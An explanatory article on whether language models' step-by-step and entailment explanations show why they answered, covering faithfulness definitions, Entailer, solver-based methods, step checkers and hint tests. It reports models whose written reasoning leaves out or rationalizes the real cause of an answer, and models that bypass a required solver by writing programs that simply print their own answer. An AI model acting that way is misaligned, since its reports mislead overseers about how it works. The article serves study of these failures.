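# What Step-by-Step and Entailment Explanations Reveal About a Language Model's Answers and Knowledge

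## What are step-by-step and entailment explanations, and what could they tell us?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. Given a question, it continues with an answer, and it can also write out reasons, which come in two main forms. In a step-by-step explanation, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, the model writes out reasoning before the final answer. An entailment explanation is a set of statements that together imply the answer, often laid out as a tree. People read both kinds to check the answer and to judge the model, but an explanation that works well for checking the answer can be useless for judging the model.

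The discussion below repeatedly uses the example "a suit of armor conducts electricity, because it is made of metal and metals conduct electricity". *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) used its two premises to introduce OpenBookQA, a test of about 6,000 multiple-choice questions in elementary science. The test comes with an "open book" of 1,326 facts, such as "metals conduct electricity". The book alone is generally not enough to answer a question. In this example, the test-taker must also know that a suit of armor is made of metal, and combine the two facts.

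### How a model writes, and why a written step may or may not matter

A model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs the whole text so far, including the question, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes lists of numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The model adds one of these tokens to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

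So anything the model has written becomes part of its input. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe this as two steps. From a question x, the model M first produces a chain of thought, c ~ M(· | x), and then an answer, ŷ ~ M(· | x, c). Once the model has written "made of metal", those words are part of c, and the model can use them to work out whether armor conducts.

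*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on how this happens. In a counting task, for instance, some components of a model draw on the written words "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5". A model also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of inference it can carry out before producing the next token. Writing steps down gets around this limit.

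But x still appears in the second line, and nothing forces the model to use c. Pan and colleagues also describe shortcuts, which are direct associations between the subject of a question and its answer that skip the link in between. A model could go straight from "suit of armor" to "conducts" without the link "metal", and it hardly needs to write out steps for a question this easy. Its activations may fix the answer before the first reason appears.

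Researchers look for this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple one for yes/no questions. It uses the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The vector w is the average of these activations over training questions that the model goes on to answer yes, minus the average over those it goes on to answer no (w = μ_yes − μ_no). A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between its activations and w. If the model more often answers yes to questions with higher scores, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

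Some models do show early traces of this kind. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could read from activations whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction of that decision flipped the behavior in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the flipped decision. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the model settles on an answer partway through the reasoning. Before that point, it moves between provisional guesses. Later steps leave the probability of the final answer unchanged, and cutting them shortened chains by up to 55 percent with almost no loss in performance.

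However, a model may not yet have decided on an answer that a probe can read. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a test on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and four-option questions. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, a probe recovered the final letter 29.4 percent of the time, against 26.7 percent for always guessing the most common letter. It reached 91.5 percent only at the end. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds that even a successful early reading does not imply that the model would give that answer if it had to stop there. Whether "it is made of metal" affected the answer therefore depends on the model and the question, and readers can't tell from the sentence itself.

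### Chains, post-hoc explanations and trees

If a user asks whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, a model might answer "yes" and, when asked why, say that armor is made of metal and metal conducts electricity. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, one that the model writes after giving the answer. The explanation cannot have influenced the answer, but it may still be accurate if the same fact about metal led the model to both. Some researchers also call a chain of thought "post-hoc" when they suspect that the answer was already determined before the model wrote the chain. Here the term refers only to the order of writing.

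An *entailment tree* has the answer, written as a statement, at its root, and each statement follows from the ones directly below it. The reader has to accept the statements at the bottom, called leaves, without further argument. The armor tree has only a root, "a suit of armor conducts electricity", and two leaves. If someone doubts that armor is metal, we can put "a suit of armor is made of steel" and "steel is a metal" below "a suit of armor is made of metal", which then becomes an intermediate conclusion.

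"Follows" has a looser meaning here than in logic. One or more statements *entail* another if a typical reader would judge that they reasonably imply it. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) told the people who built their trees to draw conclusions that "a person would typically infer", and to include all the knowledge a young child would need. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that entailment has no fully formal definition, and that programs that check it learn from examples instead. This looser standard suits ordinary language. For example, a sensible reader would still accept the argument about the suit of armor even though armor also has leather straps.

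A tree differs from a chain of thought in its shape, but you can't tell from the shape when or why someone produced the tree. Annotators working for Dalvi and colleagues started from the correct answers to school science questions and built 1,840 trees to fit them. In the Entailer system (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), a model builds trees for each candidate answer, and the system picks the answer whose tree scores best. Either procedure could produce the same armor tree.

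### Three questions about a suit of armor

An explanation is *supporting* if the answer follows from its premises, whatever process produced the answer. The armor sentence meets this test, but a slightly worse version can leave a gap that is easy to miss. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) contains graded sets of premises for the same conclusion. In one pair, each premise gets a 5 for factuality and relevance, but the pair gets only a 3 for completing the inference, because neither premise mentions that a suit of armor is made of metal. Most readers would fill that in without noticing. The premises of a supporting explanation also don't have to be true. "A suit of armor is made of glass, and glass conducts electricity" supports the answer, though both premises are false.

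An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing that materially influenced the answer. The model could have answered "yes" for reasons other than the fact about metal. It may have seen the armor question in its training text and recalled the answer, since the question appears in the title of a well-known paper. Or the user may have written "I'm fairly sure it does". If both that remark and the fact about metal influenced the model, an explanation that mentions only metal describes a real part of the process but is incomplete. If only the remark influenced the model, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the physics is correct.

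We need a definition of *belief* to ask whether the model holds "metals conduct electricity" in other contexts and applies that statement to a copper coin. Tafjord and colleagues deliberately choose a simple one, under which a model believes X if it answers yes to "Is X true?". They write "belief" rather than "knowledge" because the model may be wrong. They also mention richer definitions that require the model to answer yes to paraphrases of X and to what X implies. A model that answers yes to "metals conduct electricity" but no to "a copper coin conducts electricity" believes the general statement under the simple definition but not under the richer ones. Below, "belief" has the simple meaning unless otherwise stated.

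An explanation is *predictive* if it helps an observer foresee the model's answers to related questions. An observer who has read the armor sentence would expect the model to answer yes for the coin and no for a wooden spoon. Models tend to get such questions right, so an observer could probably predict these answers without the explanation. A predictive explanation must therefore help an observer do better than someone who has not seen it. An older test, *forward simulation*, asks people to work out the model's output from the input and the explanation. This doesn't work for the armor sentence, because the sentence contains the answer. Asking people to predict the answer to a different question, such as the one about the coin, avoids this problem.

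None of these properties guarantees the next. A model might have used the rule about metals for the armor but reach its answer about the coin some other way, so the explanation would be faithful but a poor guide to the model's other answers. Or it might have memorized a long list of objects that conduct, in which case the rule would predict its answers well but misdescribe how it gets them.

The armor sentence is a *local explanation*, which accounts for one answer to one input. *Global understanding* means knowing what a model believes or how it decides across a range of inputs. Both ideas come from earlier work on explainable AI. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which explains one output of a classifier by running the classifier on many altered copies of the input and fitting a simple model to the results close to the original. For a diagnosis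 of flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as reasons for, and the absence of fatigue as a reason against. They warned that an explanation can hold near one input and fail elsewhere, and proposed explaining several representative cases to give users a global understanding. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) state the same aim in the subtitle of *Explainable AI for Trees*, "From Local Explanations to Global Understanding". The trees in that paper are decision trees, not entailment trees.

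Weir and colleagues observe that explanations of single answers reveal only snippets of what a language model knows about a topic. They try to capture more of that knowledge with microtheories, short lists of general statements that are drawn from the model and together imply answers to many questions.

### What papers mean by "faithful"

Some papers that disagree about whether explanations are faithful are measuring different things. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Tafjord and colleagues call a chain of reasoning faithful if the answer follows from it, which is what "supporting" means here. They call a chain "truthful" if it reflects the model's own beliefs, and neither of their terms concerns the process behind the prediction.

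A third usage combines the two ideas. In the original 2025 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be procedurally correct and also to reflect the model's decision process accurately. The revision of November 2026 is less clear-cut. There Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list four criteria:

- causal relevance: changing a step should be able to change the answer;
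- causal dependence: the answer must really come from the stated reasoning;
- completeness: the explanation discloses all the critical causes;
- soundness: the reasoning meets the normal standards of logic.

They write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", since a model can reason badly, but contradict this in the next paragraph by calling the criteria "jointly necessary". Their closing summary asks only that the explanation identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how the factors relate, so they seem to want an accurate account of the model's process.

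Three variations on the armor example show where the definitions part.

| What happened | Tafjord and colleagues | Jacovi and Goldberg | Barez and colleagues, 2025 version | Barez and colleagues, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalled the answer from its training text, then wrote the explanation about metal | faithful | unfaithful | unfaithful | unfaithful |
| The model went from "armor is shiny" and "metals are shiny" to "armor conducts electricity", and wrote exactly that | unfaithful | faithful | unfaithful | unclear |
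| The fact about metal and a remark by the user both moved the answer, and the model wrote only about metal | faithful | faithful to a degree | unfaithful | unfaithful |

The shiny armor example is the best reason to keep soundness out of the definition of faithfulness. Someone who wants to find out why a model makes mistakes needs an accurate report of its bad reasoning. A definition that required soundness would call that report unfaithful, and so exclude the most useful case. Jacovi and Goldberg make the related demand that a method be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

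Researchers still disagree about the case of the user's remark. Zaman and Srivastava object to hint tests, which plant a cue in the prompt and count an explanation as unfaithful if it fails to mention the cue. They argue that a model's computation runs through many components at once, so any explanation a few sentences long has to compress and select. Such tests may therefore be detecting incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought need not describe every internal computation, but they say it should include the causally important ones, and a cue that changed the answer is surely one of those. The two sides disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest, and most of the remaining disagreement disappears if we use "faithful" for the accuracy of what an explanation contains and "complete" for whether it leaves anything out.

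### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The armor sentence is highly plausible because it is what a physics teacher would say, and it would be just as plausible if the model had picked its answer at random. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

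They argue that human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with explanations than without doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides. Human judgment is the right way to answer the first of the three questions, since entailment rests on what a typical reader would infer, but not the second.

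The remaining tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already rejected a yes-or-no judgment of faithfulness, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and someone will always find an input where it fails. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

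A plausible and correct explanation seems to be good enough for checking a single answer, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. A model could copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justify it from the textbook, and a doctor could still use the justification to check the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues take this point seriously, but they argue that such explanations encourage too much trust and can hide systematic errors, which show up only in how the model actually reached its answers. A doctor who checks one diagnosis this way learns little about whether the model will be right about the next patient.

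Many researchers do rely on chains of thought for more than that. Barez and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o sort the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chains of thought in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. In the 2025 version, 244 of the papers built chains of thought into their systems or datasets and presented them as making the result interpretable. GPT-4o's classifications matched a manual check on 83 of 100 papers. The instructions to GPT-4o were not neutral, because they began by stating that chain of thought is not interpretable.

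For the 2026 revision, Barez and colleagues replaced this with a five-level scale and counted only papers whose methods or safety arguments would fail if the chains were unfaithful. They found 217 such papers, or 21.7 percent. Another 15.2 percent showed chains of thought to readers as explanations but did not rely on them for a method or safety argument. The overall figure barely changed between the two counts, which is some evidence that it is reliable. The figures for single fields are less reliable. The share among papers on autonomous vehicles and robots was 63 percent in the first count (17 of 27) and 38 percent in the second (14 of 37), though in medicine it was near 40 percent in both.

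## Does the answer follow from an entailment explanation?

Anyone can check whether an answer follows from its explanation without looking inside the model, because the explanation contains everything they need. This let researchers build systems that accept an answer only if it comes with an argument for it. They started by collecting good arguments for models to learn from.

### EntailmentBank

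Dalvi and colleagues took their questions from ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions. The leaves of their 1,840 trees are mostly facts from WorldTree, a collection of science and general knowledge written for the same level, and the annotators wrote the intermediate conclusions. For example, the conclusion that a mirror reflects light follows from the rule that reflective objects reflect light and the fact that a mirror is a reflective object.

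Three student annotators built the entailment trees. For each question, a program retrieved facts that might be relevant. The annotators chose the ones they expected to need, joined them from the bottom up, and added whatever was missing. Someone else then reviewed each step. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole collection took about 600 paid hours. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps, but half of the trees have only one or two steps.

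Dalvi and colleagues then trained models to rebuild the trees under three conditions. In the easiest, the model received the root and only the correct leaves, and had to arrange them and write the conclusions in between. Its tree matched the annotators' tree perfectly 35.3 percent of the time. The match rate fell to 25.6 percent when irrelevant sentences were added to bring the input up to 30 sentences, and to 2.9 percent when a search program had to find the leaves in the whole collection. This scoring was too strict because it marked valid trees wrong if they were arranged differently from the annotators' trees. People who rated 50 trees from the easiest condition accepted 58 percent of them.

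In 47 percent of the faulty steps that Dalvi and colleagues examined, the conclusion did not follow from the premises, usually because the model had used a fact from elsewhere in the input. In another 41 percent, the conclusion just repeated a premise.

In all three conditions, the model received the correct answer along with the question, so it made no choice for its tree to explain. A good enough model could write a respectable tree for any answer another system had picked. A tree can explain the choice of an answer only if it is used to make that choice.

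### How Entailer chooses an answer

This is the idea behind Entailer. Suppose the question is which of two things conducts electricity, a suit of armor or a wooden spoon. The system of Tafjord and colleagues goes through these steps:

1. It turns each option into a statement, or *hypothesis*: "a suit of armor conducts electricity" and "a wooden spoon conducts electricity".
2. For each hypothesis, a language model writes premises that might entail it. In the best-performing version, the model writes six alternative sets of premises for the hypothesis at the root.
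3. The same model scores each premise from 0 to 1 for whether it is true, and separately scores whether the premises entail the hypothesis. The scores are the probabilities that the model gives to the word "true".
4. The system multiplies these scores and keeps the set of premises with the highest product.
5. It treats each premise as a new hypothesis and tries to prove it in the same way, up to three levels deep. It keeps the new branch only if this raises the premise's score.
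6. It picks the answer whose proof has the highest score.

For a statement N with premises p₁ to pₙ, the proof score is

s_proof(N) = s(p₁) × … × s(pₙ) × s_entail

and the overall score of any statement in the tree is whichever is higher, its proof score or the score the model gives it directly:

s(N) = max(s_direct(N), s_proof(N)).

Tafjord and colleagues report that the model was unsure whether a suit of armor conducts electricity but confident about both premises. They give no numbers for this case, so the ones here are made up. Suppose the model gives the hypothesis a direct score of 0.60, "a suit of armor is made of metal" 0.95, "metals conduct electricity" 0.97, and the inference 0.98. The proof score would be 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90, so the proof would make the system much more confident than a direct answer would.

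Now the system tries to prove the first premise from "a suit of armor is made of steel" and "steel is a metal". If both statements and the inference each score 0.99, their product is 0.97. This is higher than 0.95, so the system keeps the branch and the score at the root rises to 0.92. If the product had been 0.93, the system would have dropped the branch and left "a suit of armor is made of metal" as a leaf.

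Because the score is a product of numbers below 1, a proof always scores lower than its weakest part. Five premises at 0.9 each bring the score down to 0.59. The rule therefore favors short arguments from premises the model is very sure of, and it stops breaking a statement down when doing so no longer helps. For example, the model is confident that Jupiter is the largest planet, and splitting that into statements about mass does not make it more certain.

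Training the model to score arguments also required bad arguments, and EntailmentBank has only good ones. Tafjord and colleagues got bad ones by having an early version of the system generate arguments for wrong answers. One such argument was that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers then judged separately whether each premise was true and whether the conclusion followed. In the rabbit argument, the conclusion follows from the premises, but the premise that animals have six legs is false. Labeling the whole argument "bad" would have trained the model to score valid inferences like this one as invalid.

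### How good the proofs are

Choosing answers by proof had almost no effect on accuracy. On 500 questions from OpenBookQA, Entailer got 75.2 percent right, the same as when the same model scored the hypotheses directly. On 557 questions from QuaRTz, a test about how one quantity changes with another, it got 75.4 percent with proofs and 74.1 percent without. Deeper proofs made no significant difference either. Answering a question with four options by proof took about six minutes.

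Six people then compared Entailer's proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system that can also write explanations, without knowing that the two came from different systems. They said the conclusion clearly followed in over 70 percent of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34 percent of Macaw's explanations. They judged about 90 percent of Entailer's premises correct. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57 percent of the pairs and Macaw's in 23 percent.

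This large gap comes from a comparison made under favorable conditions. It covered only one-step proofs of correct answers, and it is much easier to argue well for something true. The raters also worked at the institute that built both systems. Even so, up to three in ten proofs did not clearly support their conclusion, although a model had already checked each one.

Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 OpenBookQA questions that Entailer got wrong and the direct method got right. A third of the failures came from a false premise. For example, one proof concluded that desert plants grow closer together because deserts contain little water and plants "are forced to grow closer together to conserve water". The conclusion follows from the premises, but desert plants actually grow farther apart. Another 20 percent of the failures came from questions that were ambiguous or had more than one defensible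 answer.

The remaining 47 percent were bad inferences. The most common kind, at 20 percent of all failures, was the near-tautology, such as "a wooden spoon conducts electricity, because electricity can flow through a wooden spoon". The answer does follow from such a proof, but the proof gives no reason to believe it. The scoring rule doesn't filter out these proofs, because a paraphrase entails the original almost perfectly. The proof therefore scores about as high as the paraphrase does on its own, and can win through a lucky choice of words.

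Other failures look more like ordinary human mistakes. One proof derived that cooking requires a fire from the premises that cooking requires heat and that fire can provide heat, but food can be heated in other ways. Another derived that seeds are often found inside a strawberry from the premises that seeds are often found inside fruits and that a strawberry is a fruit. Both premises are reasonable and the inference usually works, but strawberries are an exception.

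### People disagree about what follows

The strawberry proof is hard to classify because entailment here means what a typical person would infer, and people differ about that. The crowdworkers who labeled Entailer's training data had very general instructions, which amounted to asking whether the reasoning goes wrong. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* reports that two annotators gave the same verdict on these arguments 70 percent of the time. Their agreement was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Entailer learned to score entailment from these labels, so the second decimal place of its score means very little.

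The same paper uses a rubric of more than 30 conditions to try to improve agreement. Annotators grade each premise for relevance and redundancy, and sometimes for truth, before they grade the whole argument from 1 to 5. This raised raw agreement to 79 percent and the corrected figure to 0.53. The annotators were four of the paper's own authors and had worked out the conditions together, which may explain some of the improvement, but they still often disagreed.

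They were also much stricter than the earlier annotators. Only 27 percent of about 1,000 arguments written by ChatGPT and GPT-4 got a 4 or 5, the grades that count as entailment. Some of the arguments were for wrong answers and deserved to fail, but many of the rest failed in ways a casual reader would miss. In one, the conclusion was that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The premises were that the canyon's changes include widening, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but none connects erosion with widening, and the argument got a 2.

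The finding that over 70 percent of answers clearly follow from their explanations depends on who is judging and how carefully. A stricter judge would probably have given lower figures for both Entailer and Macaw, and there is no agreed standard for deciding which judge is right.

### What a winning proof explains

Tafjord and colleagues say that Entailer's proofs show how an answer was derived, which is a stronger claim than saying that the answer follows from the proofs. The stronger claim is reasonable for the system as a whole. The system picks the answer with the highest-scoring proof, so different scores could have produced a different answer, whereas an explanation written after the answer can't have affected it.

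Even so, the winning proof explains only part of the choice, which also depends on how the proofs for the other answers scored. A proof that scores 0.40 wins if the next best scores 0.35. Someone who reads only the proof about armor doesn't learn how close the wooden spoon's score was. A complete explanation would include the losing proofs and their scores.

The proof also doesn't show how the same model answers without building one. The two methods were equally accurate on OpenBookQA, but not always right on the same questions. In 51 cases, the proofs led to a wrong answer where the direct method was right. If that count comes from the version that scored 75.2 percent, there must also be 51 cases of the reverse, since the totals are equal. One method would then be right and the other wrong on about a fifth of the test. So we can't assume that Entailer's tree for the armor question describes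 what the model does when it answers that question directly.

Tafjord and colleagues had this problem when they combined the methods by taking whichever answer had the highest confidence, direct or by proof. The chosen answer did not have the best proof in 16.8 percent of OpenBookQA questions and 14.2 percent of QuaRTz questions. They acknowledge that the combined system loses the guarantee, and it was not significantly more accurate.

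Finally, the guarantee doesn't cover how the model arrives at its scores. The tree shows that a score of 0.97 for "metals conduct electricity" helped make armor the answer, but not why the model gave that sentence 0.97 or why it gave the inference its score. Entailer replaces one unexplained judgment about armor with several unexplained judgments about simpler statements. The simpler statements make the answer easier to check, but they reveal little more about how the network works.

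### Hiding the question, or handing over to a solver

Another way to tie an answer to the written steps is to limit what the model sees when it draws a conclusion. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) describes a system in which a model reads the question and a list of facts, then selects a few of the facts. The same model, with a different prompt, draws a conclusion from the selected facts alone, without seeing the question. The conclusion joins the list, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds. The last conclusion is the answer.

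If the selected facts are "a suit of armor is made of metal" and "metals conduct electricity", the model has to draw its conclusion from those two sentences. A user's remark in the question can't influence it, because the remark isn't in its input. Creswell and colleagues also had to stop the model from inventing facts, which it often did when it wrote out its own selection. They had it score the facts on the list and take the most probable one instead. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes a later version that keeps this restriction.

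On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters performed almost three times as well with the method as when it answered directly, and almost twice as well as with a chain of thought. But models in 2022 were bad at this sort of task. The largest that Creswell and colleagues tested, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6 percent above chance on 38 such tasks. The gains are therefore weak evidence about current models, and the method's design is the more lasting contribution.

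The design still has a gap because the model sees the question when it selects facts, so it could settle on an answer first and then select facts that lead to it. The trace would correctly show which facts produced the conclusion, but not why the model chose them. The method also needs a list that contains every necessary fact, and most questions don't come with one.

A more drastic option is to have a conventional program work out the answer. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each question into a mix of plain-language comments and computer code. An ordinary interpreter or planner, which they call a solver, then ran the code. When asked whether an apple would sink in water, the model wrote the densities of the apple (0.75 grams per cubic centimeter) and water (1 gram per cubic centimeter), and a rule that the answer is yes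 only if the apple is denser. The solver compared the densities and returned "no".

Here the answer comes from the written chain, because the solver receives no other input. With the model Codex, the method was also more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on most of ten tests. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it scored 72.3 percent against 63.3. Most of this accuracy depended on the solver. When Lyu and colleagues kept the code but had the model state the result itself, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 50.8 points. The method did worse on StrategyQA (63.0 against 72.5 percent), which asks questions like whether Aristotle used a laptop. Those questions are often hard because they require recalling facts, which a solver doesn't help with.

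A solver also can't check whether the code is correct. If the model had given the density of an apple as 1.5, the solver would have concluded just as reliably that apples sink. On StrategyQA, human raters judged only 66.7 percent of the chains behind correct answers to be fully correct, although a few of their objections were mistaken. Because the questions have only two possible answers, a flawed chain often reaches the right one. For example, one chain listed Afghanistan and India as countries in Pakistan but still reached the correct answer that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success.

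Lyu and colleagues concede that the translation remains opaque, since nobody can see why the model wrote one program rather than another. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems and promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition conflates whether the answer follows from the program with whether it answers the original question. If the formulation is wrong, the answer still follows from the program but answers a different question. A correct formulation also doesn't rule out that the model solved the problem itself instead of leaving it to the solver.

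Recent evidence suggests that models often start solving the problem before they write the program. Current models usually write a long chain of thought first. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) gave three such models scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks, and told them to write a program and leave the solving to it. In 85 percent of 2,000 cases, the model began solving the problem in its chain of thought anyway, and it usually reached a complete answer.

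In most cases the program computed the answer from scratch, so the model's earlier work on it was wasted. But 9 percent of the programs that ran took something from the model's earlier answer, and 47 of them simply printed it. A program that prints a correct answer passes every test based on its output, and all 26 that did so passed. When the earlier answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, while 32 percent of the independent programs still got the right result.

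A program that only prints "Tuesday at 10:30" is like a near-tautological explanation. The solver runs the program and the answer follows from it, but the reasoning happened outside the program. Lyu and colleagues' guarantee applies to this program as it does to any other.

Amonkar and colleagues found that warning the models against this reduced it by only about a quarter. Replacing every time, name and duration with a placeholder, and supplying the real values only when the program ran, worked much better. It cut the amount of text spent on solving by 97 percent, with no loss of accuracy. *Selection-Inference* uses the same trick, since its model can't jump to the answer without the information it would need. The trick only works if the values can be separated from the structure of the problem, and the question about armor has no obvious values to hide. Amonkar and colleagues tried it on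 two of their four types of task.

### Checking a chain of thought step by step

Most chains of thought are ordinary prose that no solver will ever run. Several recent systems check whether each step in that prose follows, without changing how the model reasons. This approach depends on an assumption that *Verify to Amplify* (2026) spells out: we can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. That is plausible for deciding whether a step is correct, but it doesn't help to decide whether the model needed the step.

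In Feng, Weir and colleagues' *VeriCoT* (2025), a language model translates each step into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the formula follows from what came before. In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and may qualify for a benefit in 2023. The second step of the chain is that Charlie is at most 18. This does not follow from his birth year alone, so the system prompts a model for a missing premise. The model supplies "someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year", and with this premise the step passes. A step counts as ungrounded if no acceptable premise is found, and as a contradiction if it conflicts with earlier statements.

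The results depend heavily on the subject. The last column here follows from the other figures.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct overall | Correct among chains that passed | Correct among chains that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sets of stated rules (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

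Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer. That is true for ProofWriter, which is already close to formal logic, but in biomedicine a chain that fails is almost as likely to end in the right answer as one that passes. Many chains probably fail because they are hard to translate into logic, not because the reasoning is bad.

The argument that passes is also a repaired version, with missing premises added. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for these premises, only 3.3, 2.9 and 0.6 percent of the chains passed. People leave out obvious premises too, so this isn't a serious fault, but it means the checked argument contains statements the model never wrote in its chain. Another model judges whether these statements are acceptable, and it accepted 84 to 93 percent of the common-sense ones, depending on the test.

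An example from Feng and colleagues shows how easily the formal version can differ from the intended meaning. They write that if the step had wrongly put Charlie at 15 at most, the system would have reported a contradiction. But the added premise is only that he is at most 18, which is compatible with his being 14. By their own rules, the step would be ungrounded, not contradictory. To find a contradiction, the system would also need the premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023, which the formal version doesn't include.

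*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar check while the model is still writing. Each step gets a single score based on whether its premises are consistent and come from the problem or acceptable common knowledge, and whether the solver confirms its conclusion. The solver does this by checking that the premises contradict the conclusion's negation. If the score is too low, the model gets a short report of what went wrong and must rewrite the step.

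LogicTrack was tested with seven models on eight sets of questions. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, unaided Gemini 2.5 gave the right answer 79.3 percent of the time, but 75.6 percent of its steps failed the check. With LogicTrack, the share of failed steps dropped to 27.8 percent, and accuracy fell slightly, to 77.6 percent. LogicTrack raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy across all eight sets from 70.7 to 78.5 percent. But on three of the eight sets, including tax law, more of Gemini's steps failed with LogicTrack than without it.

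Hu and colleagues also trained models on examples of failed steps followed by corrections, to teach them to backtrack without a solver. This raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 68.1 percent, from 56.8 percent with the live checks. But its score fell from 47.2 to 39.2 percent on a measure that gives each correct answer credit only for the share of its steps that pass. Training can therefore improve a model's answers while making its arguments worse, so a higher test score is not evidence that the steps have improved. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write steps that are easier to verify.

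Other projects use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can rigorously check mathematical proofs. The computer checks only the Lean translation of a claim, and *FaithSieve* (2026) points out that a successful proof is not enough if the translation differs from the original. It also warns against checking too coarsely. If a chain argues from a to b and from b to c, a proof that a implies c leaves both steps unchecked. *Magenta* (2026) has a language model compare the Lean statement with the question and the proposed answer, so whether they match is still an informal judgment. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) also accepts that models make translation mistakes, and adds a looser kind of reasoning for cases where the strict logic fails.

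Even with a perfect translation, Lean's verdict can differ from the reader's because "false" can mean two things. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) found that Lean's verdicts matched 99.0 percent of the "true" labels in a reasoning test but only 36.6 percent of the "false" ones. The test labels a statement false if it can't be derived from the premises, whereas Lean requires a proof of its negation. If the only premise is "metals conduct electricity", the test would label "a wooden spoon conducts electricity" as false, and Lean would leave it open. Both readings are valid, and most people would switch between them without noticing.

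The most thorough design has the model write its steps in Lean from the start. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), each step is a formula with a list of the earlier steps it depends on and the rule it applies. The last formula must be identical to one of the answer options. The paper says that this makes "the model's decision process transparent and verifiable". But the instructions tell the model to first do its "internal reasoning" in a separate block of text, and then write the formal steps as a summary. If the model chooses an option in that first block and then writes valid steps that end with it, every step will pass even though the formal steps didn't determine the choice.

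## Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

An explanation can be valid at every step and still leave out whatever decided the answer. Researchers usually can't see what decided it, so in a hint test they supply a cause themselves by adding a cue that points to a different answer.

### How a hint test works

Zaman and Srivastava set out the usual procedure. For the armor question, it would go like this:

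1. Ask the model which of four objects conducts electricity. Suppose it picks the suit of armor.
2. Choose one of the other options at random and add a cue for it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is the wooden spoon".
3. Ask again, and keep the case only if the model now picks the spoon.
4. Check whether the new chain of thought mentions the professor. Another language model usually does the checking.

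If the chain includes only the argument that wood contains moisture and moisture conducts electricity, the tester counts it as unfaithful. The score is the share of switched answers whose chains mention the cue.

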